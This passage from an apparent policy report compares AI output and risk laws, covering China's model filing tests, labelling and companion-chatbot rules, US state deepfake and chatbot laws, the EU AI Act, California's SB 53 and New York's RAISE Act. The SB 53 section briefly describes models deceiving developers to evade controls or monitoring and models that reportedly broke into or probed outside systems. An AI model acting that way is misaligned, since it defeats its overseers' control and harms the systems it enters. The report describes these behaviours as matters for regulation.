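2. For a public generative AI service, it then submitted a second and much larger set of documents. These included a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
3. It created test accounts so that the provincial office of the CAC could question the model before launch. Some lawyers said that the CAC had passed this work to outside agencies.
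4. If the answers did not satisfy the regulator, the company fine-tuned the model and submitted it again, sometimes several times.

The interviewees gave conflicting accounts of some points, including whether provincial offices ran tests themselves or only forwarded documents to Beijing. The procedure was also changing from month to month, so the details may now be different.

The CAC does not publish its test questions. All the insiders Bit Wise interviewed expected content control to be the priority. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, reported that provincial offices often demanded higher scores than the standard requires. It recommended that developers prepare at least 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and show a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. NetEase has a commercial reason to make filing sound difficult, but sampling error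 alone is a good reason to leave some margin.

Scholars have disagreed about whether filing amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, wrote that many companies merely had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Evidence gathered by Bit Wise supports Sheehan's view. Under the 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms, a company could register up to ten working days after launching a service, but providers of generative AI had to let officials test the model before launch, and the officials could keep it offline.

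A company can't formally fail the filing process, because it can always revise its model and try again. The government publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China, about 45% of which had completed a filing. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

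This power to delay a launch probably matters more to a large provider than the fines do. It also gives the regulator direct influence over fine-tuning, since a company that needs approval will keep adjusting the model until officials accept its answers. Products for businesses face less pressure. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may therefore focus on corporate customers, or launch abroad while they wait.

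### How many services have filed

An app that directly calls a model whose provider has completed the full filing goes through a lighter procedure, in which the app's operator registers with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The counts below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the CAC's November 2026 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The figures for 2024 are the totals at the end of 2025 minus the additions made in 2025.

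| Date | Services with a completed filing | Registered apps and functions |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In September and October 2026 alone, 133 services completed a filing. Foreign companies have filed too. According to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, the CAC announced filings in July 2026 for seven services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI. For services that run on phones, the standard requires software on the phone that checks outputs against a keyword library and keeps safety logs.

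With this many filings, the regulator may struggle to test each model thoroughly. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was already having trouble keeping up. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Beijing had cut the average filing time to two months, which it credited to one-to-one guidance for companies. Shallower tests could also explain the change.

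### Labels on AI-generated material

Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry visible or embedded identifiers, according to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. An embedded identifier is software-readable information inside a file. Like California's chatbot notice, these identifiers require no change to the model, because ordinary software can add them afterwards.

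Operators must also disclose which model they use. Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), a notice from Beijing, requires live apps to show the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product page, and to add the labels. An inspector can check this by opening the app.

AI-generated material is harder to identify when it is posted without a label. Officials have pursued the people who post such material as well as the companies that generate it. The Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) links to an earlier report of action against 13,421 accounts over false information that lacked AI labels.

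### Rules for human-like chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for human-like AI on 27 December 2025. It issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users (CAC, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). The final rules apply only where that emotional interaction is ongoing. They exclude customer service, work assistants, educational services and general question-answering (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

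The rules repeat the political bans of the Interim Measures and add new ones. A companion chatbot must not encourage or glorify suicide, emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions, or flatter them so much that it damages their real relationships. Providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors. Training data must be consistent with core socialist values, so these rules, like the standard, also apply to how a developer builds its model.

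Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must remind them every two hours of continuous use how long they have been on the service. California's reminder comes every three hours and goes to known minors, whether or not they seem dependent. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, the Chinese provider must step in and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. SB 243 requires a protocol that refers such users to crisis services.

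These duties again come with procedural requirements. A provider must assess the service's safety and report to the provincial office of the CAC before launch, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must verify the assessment before listing the app. Fines for serious violations run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. A popular companion app could easily pay that, so removal from app stores is the more serious threat.

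In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the rules for being loosely defined and unclear about which companies they bind. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which would help where a start-up runs a companion app on another company's model.

### Enforcement campaigns

In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against misuse of AI, part of an annual series called Qinglang ("clear and bright"). The first phase targeted weak content filters, missing labels, data poisoning (the deliberate corruption of training data) and companies that had not completed a filing. According to *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026), a report on the state portal China.org.cn, authorities removed more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. They also deleted over six million items of content and took nine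 open-source datasets offline.

The second phase focused on harmful content, such as AI-generated falsehoods, impersonation and material harmful to minors. Xinhua reports that by 2 September, authorities had removed another 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The CAC reported that ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and other leading chatbots had tightened their review of training data and outputs in response.

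The totals show that the authorities act on these rules at scale, but they are weak evidence of how well chatbots comply. The CAC compiled them itself and did not separate products removed for missing paperwork from those removed for what they generated. The penalties it publicised were for social media accounts that used face-swapping tools to impersonate public figures, and for platforms whose AI characters produced sexual dialogue. Many of the deleted items were probably posts by users. The totals do not measure how often a chatbot with a completed filing still gives a forbidden answer or refuses a question that the standard requires it to answer.

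## Output laws outside China

Democracies have mostly regulated AI output one problem at a time, such as fake videos of candidates or chatbots that befriend children. American states have been among the most active. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. The table compares the main laws.

| Law and duty | Duty-bearer | Trigger | Proof of breach | Penalty | Who may sue or enforce |
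|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota section 609.771: do not share election deepfakes | Anyone who shares one or agrees to | Set periods before party conventions and elections | A realistic fake, shared without consent, knowingly or recklessly, to hurt a candidate or sway a vote | Usually up to 90 days in jail and $1,000; up to five years and $10,000 for repeat offenders | Prosecutors; the person depicted and injured candidates can seek a court order |
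| California AB 2655 (unenforceable since 2025): remove or label election deepfakes | Platforms with at least 1 million Californian users | A report from a resident near an election | Material still up or unlabelled after 72 hours, and a platform that knew or was reckless | Court order only | Candidates, officials and public prosecutors |
| California AB 2839, 2026 version: do not distribute deceptive election material | Distributors, except online platforms | The 30 days before an election, and for some material 38 days after | Knowing distribution of a fake, with malice | Damages, legal fees, court order | The person depicted, candidates, campaign committees, election officials |
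| California's 2019 bot law: disclose a bot | Whoever uses the bot | An attempt to deceive somebody over a sale or a vote | An undisclosed bot and the intent to deceive | None of its own; general consumer law applies | Mainly public prosecutors |
| California SB 243: notices and self-harm protocol | Operator | A user who could mistake the chatbot for a human; a known minor; for the protocol, any service | Missing notice or protocol | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Anyone injured |
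| Oregon SB 1546: notices, protocol, limits on engagement techniques | Operator | As in California, plus users the operator has reason to think are minors | Missing notice or protocol, or a banned technique | $1,000 per violation or actual damages | Anyone injured |
| Washington HB 2225: notices, protocol, limits on engagement techniques | Operator | Every conversation, with stricter rules for minors | Missing notice or protocol, or inadequate measures | Remedies under the Consumer Protection Act | Injured users and the Attorney General |
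| New York's companion law: notices and protocol | Operator | Every conversation; signs of suicidal thoughts | Missing notice or protocol | Up to $15,000 a day | Attorney General |
| Minnesota's nudification law: do not let users undress people in images | Whoever owns or controls the tool | Any tool that needs no technical skill | One realistic image of an identifiable person | Up to $500,000 per use, plus up to triple damages | Attorney General and the person depicted |
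| Take It Down Act, platform duty: remove intimate images | Platforms that host users' posts | A valid request from the person depicted | Image still up after 48 hours | Civil penalties | FTC |
| EU AI Act, Article 50: disclose and label AI | Companies that supply AI systems, and those that use them | Conversation with a person, or synthetic content | Missing notice, mark or label | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | National authorities |
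| US order on "woke AI": supply neutral, truthful models | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | A federal contract | Deliberate ideological slant, or missing documents | Loss of the contract, plus the cost of removing the model | The agency that bought the model |

### Election deepfakes

Minnesota's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, section 609.771 of the state's statutes, makes it a crime to share a deepfake near an election. Prosecutors must show that the person who shared it knew it was fake, or was reckless about whether it was, and meant to harm a candidate or influence the result. A candidate convicted under the law forfeits the nomination or office. Someone who generates a fake video but keeps it private commits no offence, and neither does the company whose model generated it.

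Minnesota's election deepfake law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. A federal appeals court reasoned that videos labeled as parody do not meet that definition, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*.

California passed two election laws in September 2024. One of them, AB 2655, the California Legislature's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024), applied to platforms. Skadden's *California Enacts New Laws to Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content* (2024) notes that the definition of a platform included search engines and advertising networks. Its definition of deceptive content mentioned "the output of chatbots", but the act placed no duty on the companies behind the chatbots. When a resident reported a fake, the platform had to reply within 36 hours and remove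 or label the material within 72. It also had to find and remove copies of material it had already taken down.

The other law, AB 2839 (the California Legislature's *Elections*, 2024), applied to people and campaigns that distributed deceptive election material. It originally covered the 120 days before an election and let anyone who had seen the material sue. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, the political parodist Christopher Kohls sued over both laws on the day the governor signed them. A federal judge struck both down in August 2025.

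The legislature then rewrote AB 2839. The new version, which GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026) reproduces, took effect on 19 September 2026, in time for the November elections. It shortens the period covered before an election to 30 days and exempts satire that a reasonable person would recognise as satire, even without a label. The person depicted can sue, but ordinary viewers no longer can. Excluding viewers may not weaken enforcement much, because candidates could always sue and have the strongest reason to. Plaintiffs must still prove their case by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil suits.

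None of these laws gives a developer a direct legal reason to train its model differently. A developer that also runs a social network would have had duties under AB 2655, but only for the network.

### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

California's first chatbot disclosure law, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, took effect in 2019, before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. The law probably doesn't cover a companion app that claims to be human so that users enjoy it more. The California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), or AB 410, would have amended the law, but a committee shelved it in August 2025.

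Utah and Maine do not require proof of that intent. A business in Utah must disclose that it is using AI if a consumer clearly asks, and licensed professionals must disclose this without being asked in high-risk conversations, such as those about health. Maine requires a notice whenever a reasonable consumer could mistake a business's chatbot for a person. A transcript could often prove a breach of either law, whereas a breach of California's law also depends on what the person using the bot to communicate with others meant to achieve.

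### Companion chatbots

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed companion chatbot laws. All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to maintain a protocol for users who may harm themselves, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

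Operators could avoid some of these laws by changing their chatbots to fall outside the legal definitions. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) sets out the Oregon, Washington and California texts side by side. Oregon's law covers a system only if it remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. Because a system must do all three, an operator might avoid the law by stopping its chatbot from asking unprompted emotional questions. The California and Washington definitions depend on what a system can do, so the same change probably wouldn't help there.

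**Reminders.** Oregon's notices follow California's pattern. Washington requires a general notice at the start of every conversation and at least every three hours, even if nobody would mistake the chatbot for a human. New York's 2025 companion law follows a similar schedule. For minors, Washington shortens the interval to one hour, compared with three in California and Oregon, but doesn't require the chatbot to suggest a break.

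California's reminders for minors are required only if the operator knows that the user is a minor, so operators have an incentive not to find out users' ages. Oregon's rules also apply if the operator has "reason to believe" that the user is a minor, and Washington's also apply if the service is directed at minors. Colorado and Georgia go further and require reasonable methods to estimate age, though Georgia does so only where the risk of sexual content justifies it. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that some operators may find it easier to show hourly notices to everyone than to keep separate schedules for minors and adults.

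Even the timing can be unclear. California requires the reminder during "continuing" interactions but does not specify how long a pause must be to end one. If a teenager talks for two hours, has dinner and talks for two more, the operator can't be sure whether it owes a reminder.

Washington also requires reasonable measures to prevent a model from claiming to be human. This is harder than showing a timed notice, because the model must not contradict the notice. Tobey and colleagues found that several other states impose a similar duty only for minors.

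California's law requires an operator to maintain a self-harm protocol, while Washington's requires it to maintain and implement one. The requirement to implement makes it easier to challenge a company whose protocol seems adequate as written but fails in practice. Washington's protocol must cover eating disorders and include reasonable measures to prevent content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it.

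Oregon's law requires a protocol that uses evidence-based methods to detect suicidal thoughts or intentions and refers the user to the 988 crisis line. If the user keeps expressing them, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. The law doesn't define that intervention, so a second message with the same telephone number might be enough, or the operator might have to bring in a human.

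Oregon and Washington, like California, require operators to disclose how many crisis referrals they make each year. A high number may mean that a service is good at detecting distress, attracts more distressed users, or refers many users who are not in distress. Nobody can use the number to compare operators without also knowing how many users each service has and how many cases it missed.

California has since used SB 1119, or Adam's Law, to add process mandates to SB 243, which originally required mainly notices and a protocol. The new law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. It sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’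 social media*. OpenAI supported the law. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* also provides for child safety audits.

**Engagement techniques.** Some chatbots try to keep people talking, for example by saying that they will be lonely when the user leaves. SB 243 doesn't restrict such techniques. Oregon restricts rewards that prolong minors' use of a chatbot, and bans output that simulates emotional dependence. Washington's longer list includes:

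- imitating a romantic relationship
- discouraging breaks
- urging the minor to return for emotional support
- encouraging the minor to withhold information from trusted adults
- encouraging gifts or spending to maintain the relationship

An operator can remove points and daily rewards by changing the app. Stopping a chatbot from sounding needy is harder, because the tone develops over many replies and an ordinary keyword filter won't catch it. Fine-tuning or detailed system instructions are more promising. These provisions could therefore affect a model's personality more than any notice requirement would.

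Output laws can also do harm if operators apply them crudely. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that Washington's law does not define a "trusted adult" and may be hard to apply where a family is abusive. A chatbot that always urged a child to confide in a parent would be dangerous if the parent was the abuser.

Connecticut's law is stricter. It bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, such as offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions. Almost any general model is capable of that if a user tries hard enough, so an operator may find it safer to exclude minors than to try to prove that its safeguards will work.

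In October 2026, New York's governor signed a law that strengthens the state's rules. It bans 12 categories of features in chatbots for minors, including pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and lewd conversation, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Providers must offer several ways to verify age, including at least one without government identification, and delete the age data afterwards. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

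Oregon, like California, lets injured users sue for $1,000 per violation. The total depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose a California user whom the operator knows to be a minor uses a chatbot for nine hours and receives none of the three reminders due. If a court counts each missed reminder as a violation, the operator owes $3,000, and 10,000 similar users could claim $30 million. If the court counts one violation per user, the total is $10 million.

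Washington treats a breach as a violation of its Consumer Protection Act and sets no minimum payment. That act generally lets people sue only over injury to their business or property, so a teenager who became depressed might have no claim unless the family had also lost money, though the Attorney General could still act. California and Oregon give users a stronger reason to sue, even though Washington imposes broader duties.

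### Banning a capability

Minnesota's 2026 law on *nudification*, the use of software to make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked, applies directly to the companies that provide the software. Ortutay (2026) reports that it is the first state law of its kind. The law passed 132 to 1 in one chamber and 65 to 0 in the other, and took effect on 1 August.

Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not let a user nudify an image of an identifiable person. The ban covers only results realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe them, and it applies whether or not anyone publishes the image. The user who requested the image faces no penalty under this law, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026) emphasises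 that the penalty falls on the platform.

The law is an unusually strict output mandate. It has no exception for a company that took reasonable measures, and the person depicted does not have to show that the company knew about the image. If 100,000 people each tried to nudify a photograph and a filter blocked 99.9% of the attempts, the 100 resulting images could still bring penalties of up to $50 million. A court could impose much less, but a company would have good reason to block any borderline request.

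The law covers more than the word "nudification" suggests. Its definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and buttocks, so it might cover an edit that puts a clothed person in a swimsuit. It also has no exception for people who consent to an edit of their own photograph.

The main exemption covers tools that require "technical skill", which the law defines as substantial use of a person's own technological or artistic skill and judgement to control the output. Ordinary photo editors are exempt because a user would have to paint a convincing body by hand. A service with a button marked "undress" is clearly not exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a downloadable image model that takes some programming to install, but after that may only require the user to type a sentence.

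xAI sued days before the law took effect. A judge refused to suspend it, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) reports.

The federal Take It Down Act applies only after someone has published an intimate image or threatened to. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. But the victim must first discover the image, and by then it may have spread to sites that ignore American law. Minnesota's approach prevents more of the harm, but it works only against tools whose owners the state can identify and sue.

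In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU member states agreed to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban covers systems built to produce such images and systems without reasonable safeguards against producing them. The deadline for compliance is 2 December 2026. A general image generator with a good filter would probably comply even if a determined user occasionally got past the filter, but the same incident could breach Minnesota's law.

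### Labels on AI-generated material

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides labelling duties between the companies that supply AI systems and those that use them. Suppliers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. They must also mark any text, images, audio or video their systems generate so that software can detect its origin. A business that uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the material is artificial. It must do the same for AI-generated text published to inform people on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

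These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Under the May agreement, suppliers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. The Commission has organised a voluntary code of practice to explain how companies can comply. Under its first draft, from December 2025, suppliers would combine several techniques, such as information stored in the file and an invisible watermark in the content itself, because no single technique is reliable enough. A screenshot, for example, removes the stored information but may preserve the watermark.

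The California AI Transparency Act takes a similar approach. Unlike the state's election and companion laws, it binds developers, because it applies to whoever "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative system with over a million monthly users. The developer must provide a free tool that lets people check whether its system made or altered an image, video or recording. The California Legislature's 2025 amending law, *California AI Transparency Act* (AB 853), postponed the start from January to August 2026.

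India has required visible labels and embedded identifiers on realistic synthetic audio and images since February 2026, and its large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are AI-generated. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users when they are using generative AI and to label its output, although the government promised at least a year without fines.

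As with China's labels, ordinary software can add file information and most image watermarks after the model has generated the output. Text is harder to mark because a reader can copy the words without the file. One method slightly changes how the model chooses between likely words. This leaves a statistical pattern that software can detect in a long passage, though heavy rewording can destroy it.

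### Slant as a condition of federal contracts

The US government has also set a standard for political slant in the language models it buys. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. A model must be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. It must also be politically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that must not distort a model's answers.

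A supplier may not deliberately build partisan judgements into its model's output unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. An agency could therefore use a model to draft an argument for either side of a debate. A supplier can avoid breaching the rule by disclosing a slant, as with the FTC's later proposal on accuracy.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued instructions for applying the order. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts for language models. They must also obtain documents about each model, including its acceptable-use policy and a summary of how it works. Users must have a way to report answers that seem to break the principles. An agency that wants to examine a model more closely can ask about training, system instructions and tests for bias. If a supplier breaks the terms and doesn't correct the problem, the agency can end the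 contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

The instructions set no numerical pass mark and prescribe no standard list of questions, so two American agencies could test the same model with different questions and reach opposite conclusions about its neutrality. China's standard is easier to apply in this respect because a provider can count refusals. American officials may rely mainly on the documents, which would make the output standard work like a process mandate.

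The order does not regulate what a company sells to the public. A developer that dislikes the terms can decline federal work, or it could give agencies a version with different system instructions. But if the suspected slant comes from fine-tuning, new instructions may not remove it, and a developer that wants the contract may change the model it sells to everyone.

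## Laws that require risk processes

Laws that require AI risk processes have applied mainly to two groups of companies. California, New York and the EU regulate the few that train frontier models. Colorado regulates the much larger number that build or use AI for decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Members of Congress have proposed also requiring outside audits of frontier developers, which California's SB 53 does not do.

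### What SB 53 covers

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

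All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the large ones must publish a safety framework and follow it. The act's civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that published no report would be in breach but would face no fine under the act.

The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

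- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes a fall in a company's share price. Because the harm must come from one incident, 60 separate suicides after conversations with a chatbot would not count. California deals with that danger through SB 243.

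### How SB 53 makes a company's own plan binding

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic, the company's safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The act prescribes no threshold, test or safeguard, and a company might satisfy the requirement on outside assessors by explaining that it rarely uses them.

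Two prohibitions give this self-written plan legal force. A large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its models' catastrophic risks or its compliance with the framework. The second prohibition exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The ban on misleading statements limits what a developer can gain by keeping its framework vague. If the developer tells customers or legislators that it runs a particular safety test on every model, that must be true.

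A company can also change its framework without approval or advance notice. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If a developer expected a new model to fail one of the developer's tests, it could apparently drop the test, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later. The main deterrent is that journalists, competitors and the Attorney General would read the explanation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

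### What developers must disclose under SB 53

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Many companies already published such information in system cards, which describe a model's tests and limits, and the act allows developers to use a system card instead of a separate report.

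A developer does not need a transparency report for a model that it keeps inside the company. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If a large developer uses such a model internally, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot see these summaries because the act exempts them from California's public-records law.

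Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Developers have 15 days after discovering a *critical safety incident* to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

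- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

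The injury requirement leaves large gaps. If a foreign government copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it to California unless somebody was hurt. Lau and colleagues also write that several AI companies disclosed in September 2026 that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, including US and Australian government websites in OpenAI's case. SB 53 probably would not require a report of such a break-in unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the act describes.

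Employees can fill some of these gaps. A frontier developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. Engineers who aren't responsible for managing these risks have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

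Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the upper tier, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The act gives no agency routine power to inspect a developer's records. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The objection is persuasive when a company secretly skips a promised test, but it matters less when a framework or transparency report is missing, because anyone can notice that.

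### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe how they manage them. Its strictest duties for model developers are in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations. These duties don't depend on revenue, so a start-up that trains a large enough model has the same duties as Google.

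Article 55 requires the developer to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks in the EU
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack

Systemic risk is broader than California's catastrophic risk. It covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths.

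These duties are too general for an engineer to follow directly, so the Commission organised the drafting of a code of practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show that it complies in some other adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that puts Article 55 into practice.

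Under that chapter, a developer first identifies the systemic risks its model could pose. It must always consider the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. It then studies each risk, partly by testing the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

The developer must then compare the results with *acceptance criteria* that it wrote in advance. These divide each risk into tiers, usually by what a model can do, and state which tiers are acceptable. For example, a developer might accept a model that explains published biology but not one that guides a novice through making a pathogen. The comparison must leave a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not release or use the model until it has reduced the risk.

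The code also calls for independent outside evaluators. A developer can do without them if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal while few organisations have the necessary skills.

Developers set their own acceptance criteria, much as they write their own thresholds in California, but a European regulator can challenge their choice. Signatories must give their safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office therefore sees more than California's regulator does. Signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may see less than in California.

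The code's deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The theft of a model's weights is a cybersecurity breach under the code even if nobody is injured.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaches until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines for intentional or negligent breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Models that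 were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU has relaxed other parts of the Act through a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the Act's implementation. The delay mainly concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software for choosing job candidates. The Commission originally proposed no change to the timetable for Article 55. It also proposed that the AI Office supervise products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would put a chatbot and the model behind it under one regulator.

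### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter than SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

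The amended act largely copies the duties in California's law, including publishing a framework and transparency reports. Like California's law, it defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, whereas the original act used computing costs. The amendments also removed a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the only part of the original act that could have made a release unlawful even if the developer had documented it carefully.

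The legislature cut the penalties as well. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the new maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original figures.

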